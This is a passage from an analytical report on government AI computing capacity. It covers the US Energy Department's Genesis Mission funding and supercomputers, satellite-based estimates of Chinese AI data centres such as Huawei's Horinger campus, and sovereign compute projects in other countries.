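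Nobody has settled how to measure the doubling. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that when a congressman asked, Energy Secretary Chris Wright suggested looking at the speed of drug discovery, or at getting "the equivalent of $2 trillion a year of research advancement" for $1 trillion. The second measure would require putting a price on research results, which is the hard part of the problem.

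By autumn 2026 the Department of Energy was describing its goal as "Super Intelligence for science". The department uses the phrase for narrow tools, whereas in most debates about AI, superintelligence means a system far better than people at almost everything. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) applies the phrase to a simulation of a fusion device, software for designing enzymes and a larger database of RNA structures. The label has changed much more than the work. Oak Ridge now calls Lux an "SI+HPC" machine (HPC is high-performance computing), though the department announced it in 2025 as an AI supercomputer.

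Genesis mainly funds tools for particular fields, so it is not an AGI project. Its list of national challenges ranges from the power grid to weapons design. Companies supply the general models. In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Genesis comes closest to AGI research at Argonne, near Chicago. ALCF's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes plans to train frontier and reasoning models there for open science. Genesis would look much more like a national AGI project if the department devoted one of its machines there to a single general model for several months.

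### How much money Genesis has

The largest figures for Genesis are commitments, and they mix cash with donated services. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Microsoft is contributing $60 million, made up of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and support, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. Credits can cost a company less than their list price if it has spare capacity, so $2.5 billion may overstate what the companies are giving up.

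The number of partners in the Genesis Mission is unclear. Burt counted more than 340 members of its consortium in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Officials told Wilkinson's publication that about 40 organisations were participating that month, and about 70 by November. The larger count may include organisations that have signed up but do little.

According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the department announced $320 million in awards in December 2025, mostly for national laboratories. It then offered another $294 million to teams working on the national challenges. It chose the first 278 projects in July 2026 and had 297 by October, when it gave 12 of the more advanced teams a total of $159 million. That is about $13 million each, enough to buy around 330 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 apiece if a team spent all of it on chips.

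Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's new AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, a little over 1% of Epoch AI's June cost estimate for Colossus 2. The laboratories are working at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that funding limits the programme's scale.

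### Whether Genesis diverts research funds

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research. The way the department pays for the awards gives this some support. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that most of the award money comes from regular appropriations. Some of it pays for work that the department's Office of Science, which has a budget of around $8 billion, was already funding. Genesis is therefore partly existing research under a new name and partly new work that competes with other research for the same budget.

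The administration's 2027 budget request strengthens the critics' case. According to AIP, it would end funding for atmospheric system research, cut Earth and environmental modelling by 76%, and focus the remaining modelling work partly on AI and Genesis. The division that runs the scientific supercomputers would lose only 1% of its funding. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027.

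At a hearing in December 2025, Gil called the work of the department's new offices "complementary" to basic research and denied that the two were in tension, AIP reported. He argued that earlier investment in basic science had succeeded well enough to create an industry. In November 2026, Gil again disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to Zhang. Wright responds that AI tools help every field.

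Wright doesn't answer Foster, because a group that studies the atmosphere may well benefit from better AI but would still need money for salaries if its grant ended. Gil's argument is better, because a new programme can build on basic science without replacing it, but that requires new money, and Congress has provided little. The cuts are still only proposals, so the evidence for diversion is stronger for 2027 plans than for money already spent. Comparing Office of Science grants by field before and after Genesis, with renamed projects counted separately, would settle most of the argument.

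### The machines

AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's Blackwell chips each have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in the same number format. The H100-equivalent (H100e) figures below use this ratio.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Approximate H100e | Backing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000+ AMD MI355X | 10,000 | Department of Energy and AMD | Running |
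| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | – | Same partnership as Lux | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Planned, originally for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Planned |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Nuclear weapons agency | Due in 2027–28 |
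| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Nuclear weapons agency | Due in 2027–28 |

### Lux and Discovery

Oak Ridge operates Lux for the Department of Energy, and AMD shares the cost under a $1 billion deal that also covers Discovery. The original target for Lux was early 2026, according to TechInformed. Lux first appeared on the TOP500 list in November, in 14th place.

The list's 64-bit test understates Lux's value for AI. Lux reached 0.22 exaflop/s on the test, a tenth of LineShine's speed, but its AI computing power is equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips, close to LineShine's 11,000.

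OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs Lux, puts the machine's total time at 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight AI chips. Genesis gets half of this, which is 1.75 million node-hours or 14 million chip-hours. The other half goes to AMD and other paying users in return for AMD's investment. AMD uses some of that half for development and testing, and offers some to new partners.

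Genesis's half is equivalent to 35 million H100 hours a year, enough for two training runs of GPT-4's size at 35% utilisation. But Genesis has 297 projects, and if they shared the time equally, each would have about five chips running all year.

Discovery is a conventional scientific supercomputer with AI added. Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects to receive it in 2028 and expects much higher performance than from Frontier, the lab's current flagship. Researchers will use it for both simulations and AI, and simulations can produce data for training scientific models.

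### Equinox and Solstice

The two Argonne machines would add far more AI capacity. In October 2025 the department announced that construction of Equinox would start immediately, with delivery in 2026, according to ANS's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). Solstice, with ten times as many chips, would be the largest AI machine at any of the department's laboratories. Oracle agreed to provide access to its Nvidia chips in the meantime.

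Progress on Equinox and Solstice looks slow. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both machines as "in the planning stages" and names the older Aurora and Polaris as the systems now supporting Genesis. The document is undated, so Equinox may have advanced further than it suggests. Equinox is also easier to build because it will go into an existing building, while Solstice needs much more money and electricity.

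### The $6 billion request

In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help it build and use a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the centre would have 100,000 GPUs, supplied by Nvidia as the anchor partner. The site, supplier and number of chips all match Solstice, so this is probably a plan to pay for Solstice under another name. If so, Argonne was still looking for investors nearly nine months after the department announced the machine.

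Argonne wants private investors to pay for most of the centre. It estimates the first phase will need at least $6 billion of private money in 18 months. The full centre's 100,000 Blackwells would need about 210 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency. Building that much capacity would cost $8–9 billion at the prices Epoch AI reports for large sites. The $6 billion would cover about two-thirds to three-quarters of the full centre, or around 70,000 chips.

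What investors would get in return is still undecided. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that partners could use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve computing capacity, and that Argonne asked them to suggest how to govern the centre and divide its computing time. Investors would presumably also get a site on federal land, laboratory staff experienced in running very large computers, and a connection to government scientists and data.

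Lux offers a possible model, but the costs are harder to cover at this scale. Spread over 70,000 chips running constantly for five years, $6 billion comes to about $2 per chip-hour, before interest, electricity and staff. If scientists got half the time for free, paying customers would have to cover about $4 for each chip-hour they used. Keeping more time for public research would also make the centre less attractive to the companies it needs.

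Universities worry that they will lose out in that trade. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, asked Argonne to keep an affordable tier for researchers and students, including those at smaller institutions. It also proposed that regional groups reserve time together so that colleges would not each need their own agreement. CASC does not say who would make up the lost revenue under either proposal. A federal promise to buy a fixed share of the hours could replace it, and lenders would probably value that promise highly, but it would require the public money that Argonne hopes to avoid using.

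### Mission and Vision

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, is buying the machines for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so its weapons laboratories rely on simulations and smaller experiments to judge whether ageing warheads will still work.

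Mission will do classified work of this kind, while Vision is for unclassified science and AI research. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028. NNSA did not say how many chips either machine would have. Even if Mission is large, a programme to develop general AI would have to compete with the weapons programme for time on it, and outside researchers couldn't easily work on a classified machine.

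### Compared with one company

Lux, Equinox and Solstice would together have about 285,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the 1.475 million at Colossus 2. Lux, the only one of the three in operation, has 0.7% of Colossus 2's total. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, also owns Colossus 1, which by early 2025 had nearly as much computing power as Solstice would have.

Discovery, Mission and Vision will narrow the gap by an unknown amount. Together they would have to supply nearly 1.2 million H100e to match Colossus 2 at its current size, and private sites will have grown by the time the three systems open. Gil himself has spoken of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press.

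Solstice could still do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, nearly twice the estimated training compute of Grok 3. That would let public researchers train a model as large as those leading companies were training in 2025, if the laboratory gave one team the whole machine.

### How researchers get computing time

Scientists usually compete for time on the older public machines. The largest scheme, INCITE, allocates up to 60% of the time on Frontier and Aurora. Researchers from universities, companies and government laboratories can apply once a year, and they need not be American. Reviewers judge the science and whether the team's software can use such a large machine. A second scheme favours work on the Department of Energy's priorities, and each centre's director keeps some time for smaller or more urgent projects. Researchers get time free if they publish their results,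 but must pay if they want to keep them private.

This allocation system suits simulations that a team can plan a year ahead, but it suits AI research poorly because a method may be out of date before the allocation begins and developers need many small runs before a large one.

Paid time on Lux is more flexible, since projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours per six months, enough to use 3,200 chips for 18 days or about 320 chips for the full six months. This is a fifth of the compute needed for a GPT-4-sized training run, so it suits a company or a well-funded institute much better than a single university group. Security rules already permit export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to add support for military technical data and health records.

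For smaller users, the Energy Department is building the American Science Cloud, which would give researchers a single way to access several laboratories' machines and data. A Department of Energy (2026) presentation describes the goal as making "complex infrastructure simple for users". Argonne already runs language and scientific models as a service, so researchers do not have to set them up themselves.

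The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main programme specifically for academic AI researchers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began it as a pilot in January 2024, with computing time, data and models from other agencies and from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Researchers and teachers at American institutions submit a short proposal that explains the project and the resources it needs. Successful applicants get time on a public machine or credits for a commercial cloud service.

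NAIRR has always been much smaller than its designers wanted. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. When NSF looked for an organisation to run a permanent version in 2025, it offered up to $35 million. That can pay for people to match researchers with donated machines, but at $40,000 a chip it would buy fewer than 900 B300s. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* announces that NSF has since joined Genesis too. This could give NSF's researchers another route to the laboratories' computers.

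A typical NAIRR project can fine-tune an existing model or test a method on a small scale. To study how a frontier model behaves during training, researchers still need a company's help or a much larger share of a machine such as Solstice.

### Federal support for private sites

The government also supports privately owned clusters. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where companies could build data centres and power plants. The sites have room for large buildings, and some have strong grid connections from their years in the nuclear weapons programme.

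Faster federal permits have a limited effect because states and counties issue many of the permits that a data centre on private land needs, including most of those for gas turbines. A federal order makes the most difference on federal land, or where a power line or pipeline needs a federal review.

The federal government can help with electricity more directly, both through the TVA and by other means. In 2025 the Energy Department ordered that several old power plants stay open past their planned closing dates. It also asked federal regulators to write rules for connecting large users to the grid more quickly. These measures can bring power to a site sooner, though other customers may pay part of the cost through their bills.

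The government also supports AI companies through contracts. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to provide AI models and engineering help for military work. The government can use what the companies have built, but the agreements don't give it the right to choose what the companies train next.

The federal government gets even less from Stargate, the largest private project that the White House has promoted. Trump announced the venture in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, whose companies planned to invest $500 billion over four years. He offered to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. The announced plan included no federal investment, so taxpayers carry little direct financial risk, but the government also got no ownership or guaranteed computing time. Stargate's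 site in Abilene now has about 100 times the computing power of Lux, and OpenAI decides what to train there.

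## China's domestic chips at work and its state-coordinated network

China's government also leaves most of the largest AI machines to companies, but it has far more say than Washington in where they are built. It is trying to join computing centres across the country into one network whose capacity anyone can rent. The stated aims of the siting plan and the network are economic and scientific, so neither is a national AGI project.

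### Who does what

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, chooses which regions become computing hubs, and the National Data Administration, which it oversees, coordinates the links between the hubs. The industry ministry publishes the national totals, and the science ministry started the supercomputing internet. State telecom companies lay the fibre and run many data centres, while companies such as Huawei and Alibaba own many of the large AI sites. State laboratories have smaller machines for research. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, for example, has run a cluster of 4,096 early Ascend chips, or roughly 1,000 H100e, since about 2020.

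Provinces and cities supply land and subsidies. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a 20% discount on electricity in Xinjiang, in the far west. Inner Mongolia and two other provinces have reportedly cut power bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. Some cities issue computing vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for rented chips. Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in 2025.

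Despite central coordination, published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Its building-by-building count gives China over 24 gigawatts and the United States 56 by the end of 2026, including ordinary data centres with no AI chips. The United States had about five times as much AI computing capacity as China in 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), so China is much further behind in advanced chips than in buildings and power.

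Reported capacity has grown quickly since then. Tao quotes a forecast from the market research firm IDC that China would reach 2,782 exaflop/s of 16-bit AI computing in 2028. The industry ministry's total was already 2,592 exaflop/s in September 2026. Either China is building much faster than IDC forecast, or the ministry counts more machines than IDC does.

### "East Data, West Computing"

Most of China's internet users live in the east, while much of its cheap land and renewable power is in the north and west. The government's "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2021, steers new data centres towards the cheaper regions and improves the fibre links between them and the coast. In 2022 planners approved eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. The distant hubs are best suited to jobs that can tolerate delay, such as training and backups.

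The plan's target for 2025 was a national capacity of 300 exaflop/s in 32-bit format, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). In 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 AI centres. Officials put direct investment in the eight hubs at 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by mid-2024. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's Horinger site alone has cost roughly that much, so the plan depends heavily on companies' own spending.

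Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, is a good location for data centers. Chen reports in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* that electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour and that the average temperature is 4.3°C, which makes cooling easier. Data takes only 4 milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back, so Ulanqab can also serve users who need quick answers.

An Alibaba Cloud manager told Chen that a data centre there saves 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with other cities. That seems too high for an ordinary site. Even if the other cities charged twice as much, a data centre would have to draw about 1.7 gigawatts all year to save that amount, so the manager may have meant Alibaba's whole base in the area or its planned size.

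### The supercomputing internet and its Zhengzhou node

China's national supercomputing internet works much like an online marketplace. Computing centres offer capacity and software on a shared platform, which opened in 2024, and users rent what they need without a separate agreement with each centre. The platform can match a job to a suitable machine, but it doesn't combine distant machines into a single training cluster.

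Its "core node" in Zhengzhou, a city in central China, officially opened on 8 July 2026. The node manages the platform, schedules computing and matches suppliers with customers. It can offer more than 100,000 AI cards (boards that usually carry one AI chip each), according to Global Times' *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online* (2026), which repeats a report in the Securities Times. Both are state-run newspapers.

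The report calls the cards a "resource pool", which could mean that they all sit in one building on one fast network, or in several clusters that the node merely rents out. The report also gives no chip model, so the total can't be firmly converted to H100e. If every card were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, 100,000 of them would equal about 76,000 H100e, but many Chinese chips are slower.

### Sugon 8000

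Sugon, a supercomputer maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has built the Sugon 8000, a system meant to work as one machine. It combines high-precision scientific computing with low-precision AI training. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, report that Sugon displayed the hardware at a conference in October and describe it as "capable of supporting" over 100,000 domestic cards. That phrase describes a design limit and doesn't establish how many cards Sugon has installed.

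There is better evidence of the system's use than of its size. Sugon presented results from ten research projects, in fields from crop breeding to energy exploration, and says it has adapted more than 300 applications. Over 20 of these have run on the "full system", though Wang and Ma don't say how many cards that means. None of the results they describe is a large language model trained across the whole machine.

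Sugon 8000 also connects to the supercomputing internet, so its cards may be among those that Zhengzhou offers, and adding the two announcements to get 200,000 cards could count the same hardware twice. 100,000 cards would draw about 150 megawatts if each needed roughly 1.5 kilowatts, as a 910C and its share of the server do. The cooling for that much power should be visible in satellite images, which researchers have already used to study one of Huawei's largest sites.

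### Estimating Horinger from satellite images

Horinger, near the city of Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the ten national clusters. Huawei owns the AI chips on its campus there. To estimate how many, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, bought high-resolution images and started with the cooling equipment:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

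They infer each unit's capacity from its type and size. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the coolers also have to remove.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few coolers and probably hold ordinary servers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them. The other two zones have four apparently finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

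Satellite images show signs that some of the buildings were running. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and the fourth should follow around December.

A finished building may still have empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the surrounding district's reported occupancy of about 76%, which lowers its power estimate for the three running buildings from roughly 224 megawatts to 170.

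Finally, to work out which chips use that power, Cottier and Bye matched each building's opening date to Huawei's estimated sales four months earlier, to allow time for installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. SemiAnalysis's power estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 implies almost the same power per chip. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs supply about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to around 81,000.

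### Power and cost compared with Colossus 2

The table compares Horinger with Colossus 2 and two other Chinese sites. The figures for the two other Chinese sites come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026). The table uses Colossus 2's June size, as the usual comparison does.

| Site | Likely chips | H100e | IT power | Estimated cost | Power per H100e | Cost per H100e |
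|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Mostly Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 2.1 kW | $79,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | $8.4 billion | 1.8 kW | $68,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 MW | $6.4 billion | 5.3 kW | $200,000 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 0.85 kW | $32,000 |

Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power in August, and its share fell to 5.5% by late November as Colossus 2 grew. Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much electricity per H100e as Colossus 2.

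It also appears to cost 2.5 times as much per H100e, but only because the cost is estimated from its power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* prices every site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, regardless of its chips or location. Of that, $26 billion is for computing hardware and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The $6.4 billion is therefore the power estimate multiplied by a typical price, and is not based on what Huawei paid. The true cost is probably lower, because Huawei makes its own chips and builds with Chinese labour.

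Cheap electricity helps less than the companies' enthusiasm for it suggests. If Horinger pays the Ulanqab price, the IT power for one H100e costs about $920 a year, or $4,600 over five years, which is only 6% of the estimated capital cost. An American site as efficient as Colossus 2 would have the same bill at about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than most American industrial users pay. Inner Mongolia's stronger advantage is the large amount of power available.

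### What could make the Horinger estimate wrong

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of that range would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity in November, so the broad comparison holds despite the uncertainty in the estimate.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can throw off power estimates. Epoch AI once mistook dry coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was clearly too high. American permits often list generators and other equipment, which helps catch such mistakes. Less information is available to check estimates for Horinger.

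The occupancy figure is weaker still because it describes the whole district rather than Huawei's buildings. The site would have about 107,000 H100e if the racks in the three running buildings were full, and about 53,000 if they were half full. Some of the servers may also do ordinary cloud work, although Huawei's documents show the campus has equipment designed for large models.

An estimate of a site's computing power can be far off if it assumes the wrong chips. Epoch AI estimates that Zhangbei has almost exactly Horinger's IT power but only 40% of its computing power, because it thinks Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20s. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Zhangbei had 66,000 H100e on 85 megawatts in December 2025. Its current estimate for the same date and power is 16,000. Satellite images are fairly good evidence of a site's power, but they don't show which chips it uses.

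The chip count for Horinger can at least be checked against Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales. By those estimates, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and the site would have used around 11% of them. That share seems reasonable for one of the company's main campuses, while a share of 50% would have been a reason to doubt the method.

### How Horinger is likely to grow

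Epoch AI expects the fourth building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The fifth should hold Huawei's newer Ascend 950s. Because a 950 has a lower peak speed than a 910C, that building would add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. The H100e figure understates the building's capability, since the version of the 950 Epoch AI expects there moves data to and from memory faster than the 910C.

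Construction at Horinger has been slower than at Colossus 2. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the site took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts, while Colossus 2 took about 16 months to reach 946 megawatts. One report suggests Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed it.

### VNET and Alibaba

The data centre company VNET has a campus in Ulanqab with about 50% more computing power than Horinger, so Horinger probably isn't China's largest AI site. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance owns and uses the chips at the VNET campus, but has no firm evidence. VNET has said the campus handles training work.

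Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e there by the third quarter of 2027. The additional 265,000 would equal 30% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Several large campuses are competing for that output, so chip supply seems more likely than construction to delay this one.

According to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, Alibaba opened a large facility in 2016 in Zhangbei, a windy county north-west of Beijing. The facility predates the national plan, but the AI buildings there are newer. In an image from December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers. Epoch AI concluded that those units were off, because warm air from a running unit would have melted the snow.

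At a cost of $200,000 per H100e, Zhangbei would be a very bad investment for training, but H100e understates the H20's value for answering users' requests. Alibaba has moved its main effort to Ulanqab, where it says prefabricated modules cut construction time from 6–12 months to 100 days.

### Z.ai's gigawatt

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) notes that the company had switched on only part of it and was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

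The two numbers are far apart. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, a gigawatt of total power would leave about 714 megawatts for computing. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 475,000 chips, more than half of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March. Even ten clusters of 10,000 chips would need only 150 megawatts. The gigawatt is probably the capacity that the buildings and grid connection can eventually support, with most of the chips not yet installed.

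The report rests on an unnamed source, and Z.ai had reason to welcome it. The company had recently raised billions of dollars by selling shares in Hong Kong, and its share price rose 37% in response to the report (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). Satellite images of the site, or an account of one training run across several of the clusters, would be much stronger evidence.

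Bloomberg also reported a national plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. That comes to $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the world's 14 largest listed data centre operators are due to spend in 2026. The money would build more in China because construction costs are lower there.

### Envision's campus and the claim of a fifth of the cost

Envision, a Chinese company best known for wind turbines, opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in August 2026. Envision describes a site with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, room for a million GPUs and more than 80% of its electricity coming directly from renewable sources (Global Times, *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab*, 2026).

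Only the first 120 megawatts of Galaxy had opened, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). That is about a tenth of Colossus 2's IT power, so Galaxy is far from being the world's largest AI site. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who toured the campus in September, put its planned IT capacity at up to 800 megawatts in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Envision's 2-gigawatt figure may include cooling or later projects.

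Tan and colleagues report that Envision finished the first phase within a year at a fifth of American costs. Envision built it to order for two internet companies, which presumably supply their own chips, so the comparison almost certainly covers only the building and its power and cooling. If so, the saving on a complete AI site is much smaller. In Epoch AI's price model, cutting the $12 billion construction cost to a fifth lowers the total from $38 billion to about $28 billion per gigawatt, or by 25%.

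At that price, Horinger would have cost $4.8 billion, or about $60,000 per H100e, still nearly twice as much as Colossus 2. To close the gap, Huawei would also have to spend much less on hardware than the model's $26 billion per gigawatt. It may, since its chips are probably much cheaper than Nvidia's.

The speed of construction is harder to dismiss. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects in the same industrial zone, and found no public backlash like that in Texas. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is reportedly planning a large site in Ulanqab too, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). If Chinese chip output grows faster than expected, buildings with power and cooling will be ready for the chips.

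### Chinese institutes that aim for AGI

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. The Communist Party's Politburo did not say which it meant when it called for attention to the technology's development in April 2023, but a few state-backed institutes are clearer about which they mean.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. Its director, Zhu Song-Chun, previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's researchers define AGI as a system that can handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself and act on values of its own. A chatbot with extensive knowledge would not meet this definition if it only responded to requests.

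Zhu calls the institute's approach "small data, big task". The aim is to build some understanding of cause, physical objects and other people's intentions into a system so that it can learn from fewer examples. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and Zhu has compared such systems to parrots. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl with roughly the abilities of a three- or four-year-old, who tidies up and looks for things to do in a virtual home without instructions.

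This approach should need less training data, but it may not need less computing power, because a detailed simulated world can itself require many chips. Little is public about BIGAI's machines. The institute could make its case by publishing the total computation used for Tong Tong, along with Tong Tong's results on tests that are also used for language models.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another institute with city and ministry support, has taken nearly the opposite view. Zhang Hongjiang, then its chairman, argued in 2021 that big models and big computers were the way to AGI. That year BAAI released Wu Dao 2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.75 trillion parameters. In 2022 researchers from BAAI, Tsinghua University and other institutions tested larger models on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer and sustained more than 1 exaflop/s. About 3,000 H100s could reach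 that speed at 35% utilisation.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation also describes its work as a path to general AI. It built its Zidong Taichu models, which handle text, images and sound, on Ascend chips with help from a public computing centre in Wuhan. A city or ministry could give any of these institutes far more capacity by reserving part of the Zhengzhou node for it. For now, most Chinese developers that have AGI as a stated goal and access to tens of thousands of chips are companies, such as Z.ai.

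## How other countries buy, host and share machines

Most other governments have neither America's AI companies nor China's chipmakers, so they depend on foreign suppliers for computing power. Some buy a machine and share it among researchers, while others pay for chips that local companies run. Gulf states host clusters for American companies, and the EU wants private investors to build large sites and sell the EU part of the computing time. Officials often call the result "sovereign compute", which can mean capacity that a government owns, has on its territory, or is guaranteed on someone else's machine. The stated aims are mostly science, economic growth and independence, and rarely include AGI.

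### The count of sovereign projects

The broadest survey is *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It covers 185 projects up to June 2026. It includes projects that a government backs, ties explicitly to national strategic interests, and funds with substantial public money for domestic computing, models or data. Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects, models 32% and data 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

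The count shows how popular these projects are, but it is a poor measure of capacity. A 112-chip addition to a French supercomputer counts as one project, and so does an Abu Dhabi government cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The spending totals also mix announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi cloud, but 4,000 chips at $40,000 each would cost only $160 million, so the budget almost certainly covers a much wider programme. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, but this share reflects their ambitions more than the number of chips they have installed.

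Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) is more useful for measuring capacity because it separates chips that are running from those that operators are installing or have only announced. Its July totals cover Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the Blackwell chips in the company's large racks. Companies and governments had about 100,000 of them running, were installing 309,000 and had announced another 1.66 million, so less than 5% of the total was in use.

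The table lists the main cases, with each Blackwell chip counted as 2.5 H100e. The last column shows the compute each machine would deliver in a 100-day training run, as a multiple of GPT-4's estimated training compute. This assumes that the run uses the whole machine at 35% utilisation.

| Machine | Owner | Who decides on access | State in late 2026 | H100e | 100-day run (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
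| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German public bodies | The same bodies | Running | 24,000 | 3.5 |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Publicly funded | Government research programme | Running | 5,400 | 0.8 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | National research institute | The institute | Running | 6,100 | 0.9 |
| Hangang, South Korea | State research institute | Government and the institute | Entering service | 8,500 | 1.2 |
| Government chips at NHN Cloud, South Korea | Bought with public money | Science ministry | Running | 15,300 | 2.2 |
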